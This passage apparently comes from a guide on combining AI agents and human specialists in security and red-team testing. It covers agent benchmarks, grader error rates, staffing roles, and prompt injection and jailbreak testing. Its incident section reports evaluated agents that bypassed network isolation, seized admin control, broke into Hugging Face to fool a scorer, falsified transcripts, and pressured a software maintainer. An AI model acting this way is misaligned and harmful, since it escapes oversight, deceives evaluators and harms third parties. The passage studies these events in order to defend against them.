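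The professionals filed one invalid report and one duplicate between them. The two ARTEMIS versions filed 22 reports, of which six were invalid and one was a duplicate. ARTEMIS once reported that a default password had worked because the server returned a success code, but the server had sent it back to the login page.

The version of ARTEMIS that placed second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the average American tester's wage. The paper's summary compares $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional, but the $18 figure is for the version with GPT-5, which placed seventh. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the cost of the researcher who watched the agents throughout.

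Each side missed things the other found. Eight of the ten professionals discovered that anyone could take over certain Windows machines through a remote-control web page. ARTEMIS works through text commands and handles graphical pages badly, so it reported minor faults in the same product and moved on. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server-management panel that no professional reached. Modern browsers could not load the panel, and the professionals gave up. One professional noticed an exposed staff directory and never went back to it, whereas ARTEMIS assigned a helper to each lead as soon as it appeared.

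Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. It found all four with hints, although it needed the most detailed hint to find one of them, a database flaw. They conclude that ARTEMIS has more trouble recognising possible flaws than exploiting them.

The study was too small for meaningful statistical tests. Ten hours is short for a job that usually takes one or two weeks. The IT staff also knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked.

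The target was also an ordinary network, not an AI system. The results apply to the machines that host a model and to their passwords, management panels and storage. An agent like ARTEMIS might well have found what was wrong with the GitHub assistant's container once inside it. But the study didn't test whether an agent would check what a stranger's text could make a model do or whether one customer could reach another's data through an assistant.

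### How much one run can miss

Lin and colleagues' ranking is based on one run of each ARTEMIS version, and another run might have gone differently. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) measured this variation by having four models attack the same kind of machine 100 times each. The machine ran three deliberately weak services: a shopping site with a database flaw, a login with a guessable password, and a file server open to anyone.

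Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke all three services in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56, and qwen2.5-coder:14b, a small open model, in 25. Outages at Anthropic cut 39 of Claude's runs short, and all its other runs succeeded. An earlier draft of the paper counted those outages as safety refusals. The same kind of mistake can happen wherever logs don't separate a test that found nothing from one that never ran.

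The remaining failures came from the models. Qwen marked the job as finished too early in 52 runs. GPT-4o-mini often kept exploring until it reached the step limit, and its 100 runs followed 98 different sequences of attack stages.

Qwen found the database flaw in 44 of 100 runs on an unchanged target. If runs are independent, a company would need six of them to bring the chance of missing that flaw below 5%. The pooling formula suits this case well because the flaw is the same in every run.

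These were older and mostly small models, and Erdem's control program nudged them whenever they stalled. But newer work supports the main point. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) reports three runs of each of several agent setups, and no single run found all the known flaws. Some setups raised fewer false alarms than others but missed more flaws.

### Stronger models and the rules they miss

The models inside ARTEMIS date from 2025, and later ones are better at this work. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that GPT-5.5, which is generally available, is comparable to Anthropic's Claude Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tests agents on realistic practice networks, reports that GPT-5.5 has complex penetration ability, though it didn't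 fully take over one of the networks. Agents in that study also found previously unknown flaws in real web applications. Most did much better once they knew which addresses were vulnerable, which is consistent with what Lin and colleagues saw when they gave hints.

The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) lists direct comparisons with people for only 12% of the papers it assesses. So although the newer studies show that ARTEMIS's results understate what agents can do, they do not show how professionals would now rank against agents.

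Progress looks slowest on business rules, which state who may do what in a particular application. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Graylog, a program for managing system logs. Ordinary users were supposed to be able to create access tokens only for their own accounts. The program checked whether a user was allowed to create tokens but not whose account the token was for, so an ordinary user could obtain an administrator's token. Nothing crashed, and the program's response looked the same as for a legitimate request, so only someone who knew the rule could tell that it had been broken.

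Yang and colleagues collected 132 real flaws of this type and had six agents attempt each one twice, with and without the source code. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 23% of its attempts. Together, the agents found 63 of the flaws, or 48%. If their failures had been independent and the flaws equally hard, the pooling formula would have predicted about 86%. The agents tend to miss the same flaws, so a company can't expect to cover its business rules by buying several of them.

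The most common reason for failure, in 35% of unsuccessful attempts, was that the agent didn't work out who should be denied access to what. On one code-hosting program, an agent reported four real defects but never realised that a release it could read was unpublished and that its account shouldn't have had access.

More time and money helped only a little. When Yang and colleagues raised the limits from 20 minutes and $5 to an hour and $50 for ten flaws that no agent had solved, seven stayed unsolved. They also tried GPT-6 Astra, a stronger OpenAI model, but OpenAI's safeguards blocked every attempt. A company without special access may be blocked too.

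Agents also do better on software they recognise. Yang and colleagues disguised the applications so that agents couldn't rely on remembered reports of old flaws. When they restored the names for 20 of the flaws, the agents' success rate rose from 21% to 41%. Code a company writes to connect a model to its own records has no public history, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how agents would do on it.

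No people were tested on these flaws, and a professional given 20 minutes might also do badly. Agents also got no credit for finding other real flaws, which helps to explain why *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) is much more optimistic. It argues that agents suit logic flaws because they form hypotheses specific to each application. Its agents reported more than 200 flaws in about 25 web applications, and when given a list of flaws, they could chain some into a larger attack. People had to check the reports because some flaws worked only in a test environment. Agents can find many flaws and still have a low success rate on any particular one. That success rate matters more to a company whose worst outcome depends on one rule.

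### What the sellers of testing offer as evidence

Companies that sell human testing say it remains essential. *AI Agents vs Humans in Penetration Testing*, from the security consultancy VerSprite, argues that AI "cannot replace" human testers and that humans are more creative and better at chaining logic. HackerOne, which sells both human and AI testing, stresses that the top professional beat the best agent by 17%.

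Both rely on the ARTEMIS study, which supports them only in part. Lin and colleagues observed that the best professionals were more likely to build on a first success, while ARTEMIS tended to file its report and move on. But they didn't measure creativity, and many of the flaws in their list were default passwords, outdated software and open access. The 17% gap is between one person and one run. Yang and colleagues offer better evidence that agents struggle with business rules, but that doesn't show that people handle them well.

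*AI vs Human Hackers*, by Black & White Path, gives a second-hand account of a test by two security companies, Wiz and Irregular, in which AI breached nine of ten targets for under $10 per attack but lagged in creative reasoning. The comparison involved only one senior tester, so it is weak evidence about testers in general.

Tool vendors have commercial interests too. Snyk sells a code analyser that applies fixed rules, and *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) reports Snyk's own comparison of that analyser with AI reviewers on 20 web applications. The analyser found flaws that no AI setup found, while the AI reviewers found logic flaws and flaws spread over several files that the analyser missed. The result is convenient for Snyk, but it is plausible, and a company can check it cheaply on its own code.

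### Allocating the work by type of flaw

A workable rule is to use tools to search for flaws that somebody has already described in a form the tools can use, and to have people write any missing descriptions.

**Known patterns** include default passwords, outdated libraries and storage open to anyone. Descriptions of these flaws are public, so tools should look for them after every change, and a person should check the reports. It makes sense to use both a rule-based analyser and an AI agent if the budget allows, and to run the agent several times.

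Finding **chains of flaws** takes both tools and specialists. A tool can find many of the individual flaws, but a specialist should use its list and a diagram of the system to work out where text from an outsider could end up and what it could trigger. An agent can then try the routes the specialist proposes. Specialists may have less to do here in future, since agents have already built some chains from lists of flaws.

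The people who know the **business rules** should first write them down, for example that the email assistant may tell a manager her own team's salaries and nobody else's. A tool can then try to break each rule from many different accounts, while a specialist works by hand on the few rules whose failure would do the most harm. The hint trials with ARTEMIS suggest this would help, although none of these studies tested agents that had a written list of rules.

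**Flaws that depend on local context** need review by insiders, because even skilled outsiders lack that context. In the university test, one professional rated an exposed directory of 27,000 users as informational, but the study's reviewers rated it critical. ARTEMIS rated open access to a room-monitoring system as high severity, and the reviewers lowered it to low. The company with the email assistant should therefore have someone who runs the mail system review the findings before anyone decides what to fix first.

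## Running a test that uses both

Suppose the company with the email assistant has two weeks for a test, one specialist, and an attacker model that can run overnight. The specialist's time is the scarcest of these, so the company should use it where a mistake would spoil the rest of the work, mostly in deciding what to test and, later, which results to believe.

### Agreeing the threat model and scope

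The specialist leads this step with the mail administrator, since neither knows enough alone. The specialist understands what a stranger's email can make a model do. The administrator knows which mailboxes the assistant can open and whether it can send mail without approval. Their threat model might describe an outsider who can write to any employee, has no account at the company, and wants a confidential salary figure.

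It should also state how much the attacker can see. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who see a model's full internals, those who see its outputs with numerical scores, and those who see only its text. The outsider in this example usually sees less than any of them, because the assistant's replies go to the employee. The company should still give its own testers more access than that. Nasr and colleagues assume that attackers have plenty of computing power, and note that security researchers normally assume attackers also know the system's design. Without those assumptions, a good result may only mean that the testers ran short of time or information.

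Scope is a separate list of what the testers may touch. A real attacker could break into a supplier's mail server and write to the company from there, so the threat model may include that route, but the company has no right to try it. The scope document should name the test mailboxes, the addresses the assistant may send to, the spending limit, and the person who can stop the test. After incidents at two outside testers in the summer of 2026, OpenAI (2026) listed the arrangements it would review for such work, which also suit much smaller tests: scope, internet access, lowered safeguards, isolation, handling of credentials, monitoring, stop conditions, and who to tell when something goes wrong.

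A tool's success rate seldom reveals a poor threat model, because the tool will produce a rate for whatever it attacks. The findings themselves are a better guide. If they describe employees coaxing the assistant into writing rude poems but don't mention mail from strangers, the testers attacked the wrong thing.

### Choosing the goals

The specialist leads here too, but the goals should come from the people who would deal with the harm. Payroll staff may worry about leaked salaries, and the accounts department about a changed bank account number on an invoice. A goal like "the assistant leaks data" is too vague for a grader, so the specialist turns each worry into an outcome that a program can check, such as the assistant sending the salary in a particular test file to an address outside the company.

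Even a long ready-made list of goals is of limited help here. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a red-teaming agent from Dreadnode, the company that runs Crucible. The agent comes with a public list of 80 goals in 12 categories of harm, and the 68 goals in the paper's case study concerned harmful content and bias. A list like this is useful for checking whether an employee could get the assistant to write malware, but it can't cover a payroll file that exists only at this company.

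Before any attack runs, the specialist should try each scenario by hand with the defences switched off, to check that the assistant can do its ordinary task and that the harmful outcome is possible. If the test account lacks permission to send mail outside the company, for instance, every attack will fail and the assistant will look secure. A scenario is probably broken if no attack ever succeeds, even without defences. If every attack succeeds, the attack's goal may be so loosely defined that the assistant meets it by behaving normally.

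### Running tools for breadth

After the specialist's quick first look, the tools take the lead, because they can attack every scenario many times.

Dreadnode's agent can do much of this work. The operator describes an objective in ordinary language, and a language model chooses the attack methods, writes a script to run them, collects the results and files a report. It can draw on more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways of altering a request (translating it, for example) and 130 graders. With PyRIT and similar frameworks, operators have to write code to put the pieces together.

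The target in the case study was Llama Scout, an open model that Meta released in April 2025. The agent combined three attack methods with five settings for the request, four that altered it and one that left it unchanged. It ran 674 attacks, about ten per goal, with an average of 11 to 12 attempts per attack. The exercise took about three hours, and the operator wrote no code.

Dheekonda and colleagues report an attack success rate of 85%, which is 573 findings divided by 674 attacks. But they class only 401 of the attacks as jailbreaks, 20 as partial successes, and the other 253 as refusals. These numbers are consistent if the 573 findings include 152 refusals, which is also the number of findings with low severity, meaning that the grader scored the model's reply between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1. Leaving those out gives a success rate of 62%, or 59% for full jailbreaks alone.

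The unit of measurement is a problem here too. Dheekonda and colleagues report success rates of 96%, 100% and 100% for the three attack methods, and an overall rate calculated in the same unit couldn't be below 96%. The rates for individual methods probably measure the share of goals achieved, with several attacks tried for each goal. A buyer comparing tools should ask how many scenarios each tool broke, counting only successes that people have confirmed.

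The case study has other limits. Llama Scout was about a year old by then. The agent also attacked it without a surrounding application, so the results are weak evidence about how an assistant with mailboxes, permissions and filters would perform. One model, Kimi K2, both wrote the attacks and judged the replies, so any error in its criteria for success would have affected both the attacks and the judgments.

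Three hours was enough only because the agent used a small part of its catalogue. Dheekonda and colleagues say that comprehensive assessments in their company's own work take days rather than weeks. They did not time anyone doing the same job by hand, but the saving in labour is plausible because the agent does the programming. They acknowledge that they have not formally compared the agent's choice of strategies with an expert's, so it is still unknown whether it picks attacks as well as a good specialist would.

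An orchestrating model may also refuse the job, a limitation that Dheekonda and colleagues don't list. A refusal can stop a test completely, as OpenAI's safeguards did when Yang and colleagues tried GPT-6 Astra. The company should try its tools on a few harmless scenarios before the test and have another attacker model ready.

For the email assistant, a scanner can run first because it uses few resources, followed by an attacker model that revises its attacks. Both should cover every scenario with a nearly empty mailbox and with a full one. Before looking at the success rate, the specialist should check how the runs ended, since a refusal by the attacker model or a lost connection can look like a failed attack. It is also a bad sign if a thousand attempts only reword one idea.

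### Exploring by hand and varying the results

The specialist now leads again, using the overnight results to decide where to look. Near misses are often more useful than successes. Suppose no attack got the salary figure out, but in two runs the assistant copied it into an unsent draft reply. The specialist would ask who else can read drafts, and might learn that the assistant saves them in a folder that an outside contractor can open. The tools didn't check the folder because the goal specified an email.

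This kind of work has no natural end, so the company should set a time limit for it, perhaps three days of the two weeks. The specialist should spend most of that time on things the tools handle badly, such as routes that cross several parts of the system and attacks that develop over a long exchange of messages, which even GPT-Red has had less training in. If the specialist's notes mostly repeat what the tools found overnight, the company is wasting the specialist's time, which is its most expensive resource.

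Once the specialist has a working attack, a tool can vary the wording, the language, the sender, the length of the email and the number of other messages in the mailbox. An operator can ask Dreadnode's agent for these variations in a sentence, for instance by telling it to concentrate on the attacks that partly worked.

The variations also give a far better estimate of how often the attack works. If the specialist succeeded once in five tries, the true rate could be from about 1% to 70%. Thirty successes in 200 variations narrow the range to between 10% and 21%, at least for variations of the kind the tool writes. The specialist should read some of the successful ones, because a tool can start exploiting a different flaw. The new flaw would be useful to find, but the company would need to record and fix it separately.

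### Verifying what the grader reports

By this stage the company may have thousands of results that only an automated grader has judged. A person should lead the verification, because the main question is whether the grader can be trusted.

Graders sometimes miss real successes and sometimes report successes that didn't happen. Dheekonda and colleagues warn that language models used as graders can invent things, exaggerate severity, or count a partly compliant reply full of safety warnings as a complete jailbreak.

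False reports become a serious problem when real successes are rare. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 attempts, of which 20 succeed, and a grader catches 90% of the successes but wrongly flags 5% of the failures. The grader will report 18 real successes (90% of 20) and 49 false ones (5% of 980). Only 18 of its 67 reports, or 27%, are real, even though it judged about 95% of the attempts correctly.

On a weak system, a much larger share of the same grader's reports would be real. If 300 of the 1,000 attempts succeeded, it would produce 270 real reports and 35 false ones, so 89% would be real. As the assistant becomes more secure, each report from the grader is less likely to be real.

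Reducing false flags helps more than catching more of the real successes. If the grader caught every real success but still flagged 5% of the failures, 20 of its 69 reports would be real, or 29%, which is hardly any better. If it missed as many successes as it does now but flagged only 1% of the failures, 18 of about 28 reports would be real, or 65%. Where the goal is an action, the company can get close to this by checking the mail server's records for a message to the wrong address.

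A person can read all 67 reports in an afternoon. With 100,000 attempts there would be about 6,700 reports, and the company would need a second grader to sort them first. The second grader should work differently from the first, because two copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Somebody should also read a sample of the attempts the first grader dismissed, since they include the two successes it missed, though a small sample will probably not include either.

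The 5% error rate may be an underestimate when the attacker model receives the grader's scores. The model keeps any text that raises its score, whether the text defeats the assistant or only confuses the grader. The longer the search runs, the more likely it is to find text that confuses the grader. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure that none had succeeded by exploiting weaknesses in the scoring. Human judges also reviewed the reports at the second DEF CON red-teaming event. A company with too many results to check by hand should at least use one grader to guide the attacks and another, whose scores the attacker model never receives, to count the successes.

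The last check is to repeat each reported attack several times from a clean mailbox. When verification has gone badly, the company usually finds out when its programmers start closing reports they can't reproduce. After a few dozen of these, the programmers will be slower to believe the next report, even if it is real.

### Ranking by severity

A tool can suggest a severity ranking, but the people who run the system should decide it with the specialist. Dreadnode's platform works out severity from the category of harm and the grader's score. For example, it rates a complete leak of the developer's standing instruction as critical, while a job advertisement with gendered wording can be rated high at most.

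This is quick and consistent, but the rule doesn't account for what a particular assistant can do. If the email assistant's standing instruction contains nothing secret, leaking it does little harm. An attack that reveals only one of ten requested salaries might get a middling score and a medium rating, although the employee whose salary leaked would consider it more serious. Dreadnode's platform lets reviewers change a rating and record their reasons, then recalculates the totals.

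For the email assistant, the ranking should start with the harm a successful attack would cause, then consider who could attempt it and how often it works. Frequency should count least, because an outsider can send the same email to every employee. The ranking should also make clear to the programmers which problems to fix first. In the Llama Scout study, the platform rated 232 of the 573 findings (40%) critical, and a company that received such a list would still have to put those 232 in order.

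### Fixing and retesting

The programmers lead the fixing, and the specialist should advise them to limit what a successful attack can do rather than filter out particular emails. In the example, moving the drafts out of the contractor's reach removes that route of attack, however someone words the email.

Tools lead the retest, which needs two parts. The first is replaying the attacks that worked, enough times for the result to be reliable. Even if nothing had been fixed, an attack that used to succeed 15% of the time would still have a 4% chance of failing in all 20 of 20 replays. The second is searching for new attacks on the repaired system, because replays only test the old ones.

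Meta SecAlign's results show how much replays can miss, and Nasr and colleagues found a similar gap when testing two simpler defences. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, but the team's search program succeeded more than 95% of the time.

Grader errors can also make a good fix look less effective than it is. If the programmers removed every weakness, the grader in the earlier example would still wrongly flag 5% of 1,000 attempts, so reports would fall only from 67 to 50. A manager who saw only those totals would think the fix had solved a quarter of the problem. The company should therefore compare confirmed successes before and after the fix.

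The retest should also include ordinary work. An assistant that ignores every request in an email will resist injection very well, but employees will soon stop using it.

### Supervising the test itself

An attacking agent can do harm outside the test, so somebody has to watch it. OpenAI's technical report on its July 2026 incident, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* all describe AI agents that reached real outside systems during an evaluation. The three organisations were measuring how well models can attack, and had switched off some safeguards. A company testing an email assistant takes on a smaller version of the same risk if it gives the attacking agent a network connection.

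| Whose test | Internet access | What exposed the problem | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Restricted, but agents got round the controls | A security alert, then comparing evidence with Hugging Face | Nine days from the start of the main break-in |
| Anthropic | On by mistake | A review of old transcripts | Nearly three months or more for the earliest incident |
| AISI | On deliberately | General security monitoring | Up to three days |

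OpenAI intended to isolate its agents from the internet and from one another. But the agents shared an internal service and a login for it, and they used the service to exchange messages. An internal team saw some of this messaging in late May, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it.

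A week later the service broke down, and responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, made changes to prevent a repeat, and allowed the evaluations to resume on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI staff investigating a new alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, which suggested that the companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI then stopped the evaluation, and over the following days it rebuilt affected systems and shut down the family of models mainly responsible.

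Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the agents' messages at the time. The alert on 27 June worked, in that people investigated it and correctly identified the source. The mistake was letting the evaluation continue. A written rule to stop the test after any unexplained activity outside the task might have changed that decision.

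Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. On 23 July, the first day of its review of 141,006 past runs, it stopped its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents across six of the runs. All three involved test environments from Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it on. In one incident, the fictional company the model had to attack had a name that matched a real website's address, and the model broke into the real company's systems and reached a database.

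Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Without the review, the incidents might never have been discovered. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that one of its models had attacked a real website under similar circumstances, including the coincidence of names. The same environment had therefore caused problems for two customers, and neither customer had found the open connection before its tests began.

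Anthropic says that several precautions could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet before starting, watching the logs as the tests run, and reviewing transcripts more thoroughly. It also thinks that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models from going online. A company can easily check internet access before each run by trying to reach an outside address from the test machine and confirming that the attempt fails. It can also keep test names from matching real web addresses by using addresses that end in ".test", which is reserved for testing.

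AISI had left internet access on so that agents could download tools. The instructions named the networks that agents could attack but didn't specify how they could use the open internet. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test's limits. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Within an hour, they had ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines.

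AISI contained the problem quickly once it knew about it, but it was relying on general security monitoring because nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself. It is now adding live monitoring that can block actions outside the test's scope, and staff will have to justify internet access each time.

Faulty scenarios contributed to the incidents at both OpenAI and AISI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the OpenAI agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given tasks that were impossible, which the evaluation's designers hadn't realised. Some of AISI's instructions wrongly led agents to believe that they couldn't succeed within the rules. AISI doesn't think this fully explains what happened, because agents also broke the limits in some runs with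 correct instructions. Still, checking each scenario by hand is worthwhile for safety as well as for accurate results.

METR also concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Much of their effort went into evading a check that METR believes OpenAI never put in place. Nasr and colleagues verified their attacks by hand to guard against a far less dangerous form of the same problem.

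To find out what had happened, two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. Three people couldn't read all this, so they delegated much of the analysis to what METR calls "often-unreliable AI agents", using roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, and the records didn't include everything the agents had done. AISI, which had only 122 runs to review, combined automated scanning with expert reading.

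To make any investigation easier, the company testing its email assistant should store the logs where the attacking agent can't change them and limit the number of runs to what its staff can realistically review. Someone other than the person running the attacks should supervise, because that person has an interest in finishing them. The supervisor should be able to stop the test without asking anyone.

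That person also needs to know how tests go wrong, which is itself a specialist skill. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) listed this knowledge among the things outside evaluators need, and announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. A smaller company is unlikely to get METR's help, so it will have to find or train its own supervisor.

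## Defining the roles and recruiting for them

In the two-week test, one specialist had to choose the harms, attack the model, examine the software around it, run the tools and judge the results. Few people do all of this well, and a company that advertises for someone who can may wait a long time. It makes more sense to divide the work into roles, then decide which of them need an employee.

### Five roles

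The **model tester** decides which attacks are worth running against the email assistant, explores by hand, and checks whether surprising results are real. This person needs to understand how models fail and know enough statistics to recognise that five failed attempts prove very little.

The **security engineer for AI applications** manages what the model is connected to, including which mailboxes it can open, where its drafts go, and whether a message can go out without approval. A conventional security background suits this role because most of the failures in EchoLeak and IBM's GitHub case were ordinary engineering problems.

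The **builder of automated tools** connects attacker models to the system, writes the graders and keeps the logs. Carelessness in this role can spoil thousands of results overnight, far more than the one finding a careless tester may misjudge.

The **subject expert** judges how much harm a given outcome would do. This might be a payroll manager or, in a clinic, a doctor. The role needs no security skill and takes perhaps a few hours per test, so the company can usually assign someone who already works there.

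The **person who decides on severity** chooses what to fix first and accepts responsibility for what stays unfixed. This person needs authority over the budget and release date more than technical skill. The tester should advise but not decide, because testers have some incentive to overrate their own findings.

Many organisations haven't settled who holds this last role. Zeltser's *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* describes a survey of more than 300 security professionals that he ran with Sounil Yu. The head of security or a central security team was primarily accountable for AI security decisions in fewer than half of the organisations. One respondent in eight said several leaders shared accountability with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation hadn't yet established who was accountable. In about a quarter of these organisations, a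 tester with a serious finding would have nobody in particular to take it to.

One person can fill more than one of the five roles. At the company with the email assistant, one hire could test the model and build the tools, while the engineer who already runs the mail system takes on the application. Someone else still has to supervise the live tests.

### What a skills framework adds

Employers often start a job description from a published framework. The best known in the United States is the NICE framework, which the standards agency NIST maintains as a common vocabulary for cybersecurity work. Its work roles list tasks and the knowledge and skills needed for them, while its competency areas list only knowledge and skills.

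AI security is one of the competency areas that NIST added to its NICE Framework in March 2024, initially with only a title and a description. *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) adds 70 knowledge statements, 31 of them newly written, and 20 skill statements, 7 of them newly written. The same release revised one work role, cybercrime investigation, and added none for testing or securing AI. An employer can therefore use the framework to check what a candidate should know, but will have to write the role's tasks itself.

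The description of the area has also changed, and is now less useful for recruiting. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, reproduces the previous version, which covered securing AI against cyberattacks, containing it where it is used, and countering AI that poses a threat. The December 2025 version covers understanding AI systems and using them securely, to get the benefits while limiting the risks. This fits an accountant who uses a chatbot carefully as well as it fits a tester, so a company that copied it into a job advertisement could expect many unsuitable applicants.

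NIST's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce* distinguishes between security of AI, or protecting AI systems from attack, and security through AI, or using AI for security work such as spotting odd network traffic. NIST plans to add both to its work roles. A job advertisement should state which one the job involves.

Skill lists from within the industry are narrower. Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition Dziemian and colleagues describe, offers weekly practice in attacking chatbots, image models, agents and models' step-by-step reasoning. It says these exercises match the skills its sponsors look for when they hire or contract red-teamers. They cover most of what the tester of models does but almost nothing of the other four roles. Someone could excel at all four kinds of attack without ever having written a grader or read a permissions list.

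### How scarce the skills are

In surveys, security teams consistently say they lack AI skills, but most of these surveys don't distinguish skill in securing AI from skill in using it.

The most relevant survey comes from Pentera, which sells automated security testing. It asked 300 American heads of security and other senior security leaders about their main obstacles to securing AI infrastructure. According to an article by a Pentera employee in The Hacker News, 50% named a lack of internal expertise, 48% limited visibility into how their organisation uses AI, 36% a lack of suitable tools and only 17% budget. With 300 respondents, chance could move each figure by five or six percentage points, so expertise and visibility are effectively tied. The survey doesn't show whether leaders who lack expertise need to hire someone, train existing staff or bring in a contractor for a couple of weeks.

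*The State of AI Security* (Loukides, 2026) presents a September 2026 survey of 209 security professionals by O'Reilly, a technical publisher that sells training. Just 7% said they had no skills gap, according to Help Net Security's *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (2026). This doesn't show that the other 93% can't secure AI, because the most common wish was to get more out of the AI tools they already had, which concerns using AI for security rather than securing AI itself. Only 11% were worried about prompt injection, and people who don't worry about an attack are unlikely to notice that they lack the skill to test for it.

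In an earlier survey with a more relevant question, 33.9% of more than 1,300 technology professionals saw a shortage of AI security skills, particularly around newer weaknesses such as prompt injection (O'Reilly, 2024). The two surveys had different respondents and questions, so comparing them doesn't show that the shortage has grown.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that 41% of respondents to the 2025 workforce study by ISC2, a certification body, listed AI skills as a top priority. It also reports that nearly 60% of organisations in a 2026 study by SANS and GIAC, which sell courses and certificates, gave lack of time as their main barrier to training. The article gives neither the sample sizes nor the wording of the questions. "AI skills" could mean either kind, and the finding about lack of time is about security training in general.

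SANS separately surveyed 536 practitioners and 57 leaders. Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges* reports that 78% of organisations now use AI in their cybersecurity strategy, up from 50% in 2025. This finding is only about using AI for security, so it is not evidence of a shortage of people who can test an email assistant.

All of these sponsors sell a remedy for the gap they measured, which may have influenced the questions they asked, though the answers aren't necessarily false. The surveys are evidence that many security leaders think their teams lack AI expertise, but they don't measure how many specialists are missing or whether testers, engineers or tool builders are hardest to find.

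### Four ways to obtain expertise

A company that can't hire for every role can contract testers, invite the public to attack its systems, or bring in an independent evaluator. The table compares these options with permanent staff. Most of the entries are judgements, and the details of a contract can change any of them.

| Source | Cost | Access to confidential systems | Speed | Independence | Typical failure |
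|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | Salaries all year | Full | Slow to hire, then immediate | Low, since their managers want to release the product | They stop questioning a design they know well |
| Contracted testers | By the hour or project | Whatever the contract allows | Days or weeks | Moderate, since they want repeat business | They test what the contract lists, then leave with what they learned |
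| Competitions and bug bounties | Prizes, platform fees and staff time to check reports | Usually little | Weeks for a competition, unpredictable for a bounty | High for entrants, lower for organisers | The sponsor pays for many findings and leaves their cause in place |
| Independent evaluators | Varies widely, plus a lot of staff time | Whatever the developer grants | Slow to arrange | High if they can publish without approval | Too little time or access, and few evaluators to choose from |

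Permanent staff make sense where the system changes often. Lin and colleagues put a professional penetration tester's pay at $60 an hour, or about $125,000 for a full year before benefits. Testers who also understand AI models may well cost more. A company that changes its assistant twice a year would spend much of that money on idle time or unrelated work.

Before releasing its Beam model, the AI company Reflection commissioned 1,000 hours of red teaming from Handshake and 500 from Mercor, according to the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The work covered 13 categories of harm, or about 115 hours per category if the testers divided their time evenly. The 1,500 hours would cost $90,000 at $60 an hour, or $300,000 at the $200 an hour that the professionals in the university test effectively received. Reflection spread the testing over the model's development and used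 failures from earlier rounds to train it, which a single test just before release would not have allowed.

Reflection also hired Gray Swan to attack Beam with Shade, its automated red-teaming agent, which made up to 200 attempts per scenario. Gray Swan had trained Shade's injection attacks against Anthropic's Claude models, so the Reflection Team advises caution in comparing results across models. Anyone buying such a test should ask which models the tool was trained to attack, because a tool trained on one supplier's models may make another's look safer than they are.

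Independent evaluators are most useful when outsiders need to trust the result. The security company Irregular tested how well Reflection's model Beam could carry out cyberattacks. Beam succeeded in 43–60% of individual tasks on average, depending on the category, but completed none of the long scenarios. Irregular concluded that Beam didn't materially change the threat, which supports Reflection's low rating of the risk. This conclusion is more credible coming from Irregular than from Reflection's staff, though readers learn of it through Reflection's report.

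There are few outside evaluators, so one evaluator's mistakes can affect several clients. ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all used test environments that Irregular hosted. The other common limit is access, since few developers would give an outsider as much access for a routine check as OpenAI gave METR after the July 2026 incident.

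Legal rules may also restrict the choice of evaluator. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most capable models to use adequately qualified outside evaluators. It wouldn't apply to a firm that only connects a model to its email. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. Enrolment identifies an auditor but isn't evidence that they can find an injection. A company commissioning a formal audit should check the current text of AB 1405 and Illinois SB 315 before appointing an auditor.

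### What sponsors and entrants get from competitions

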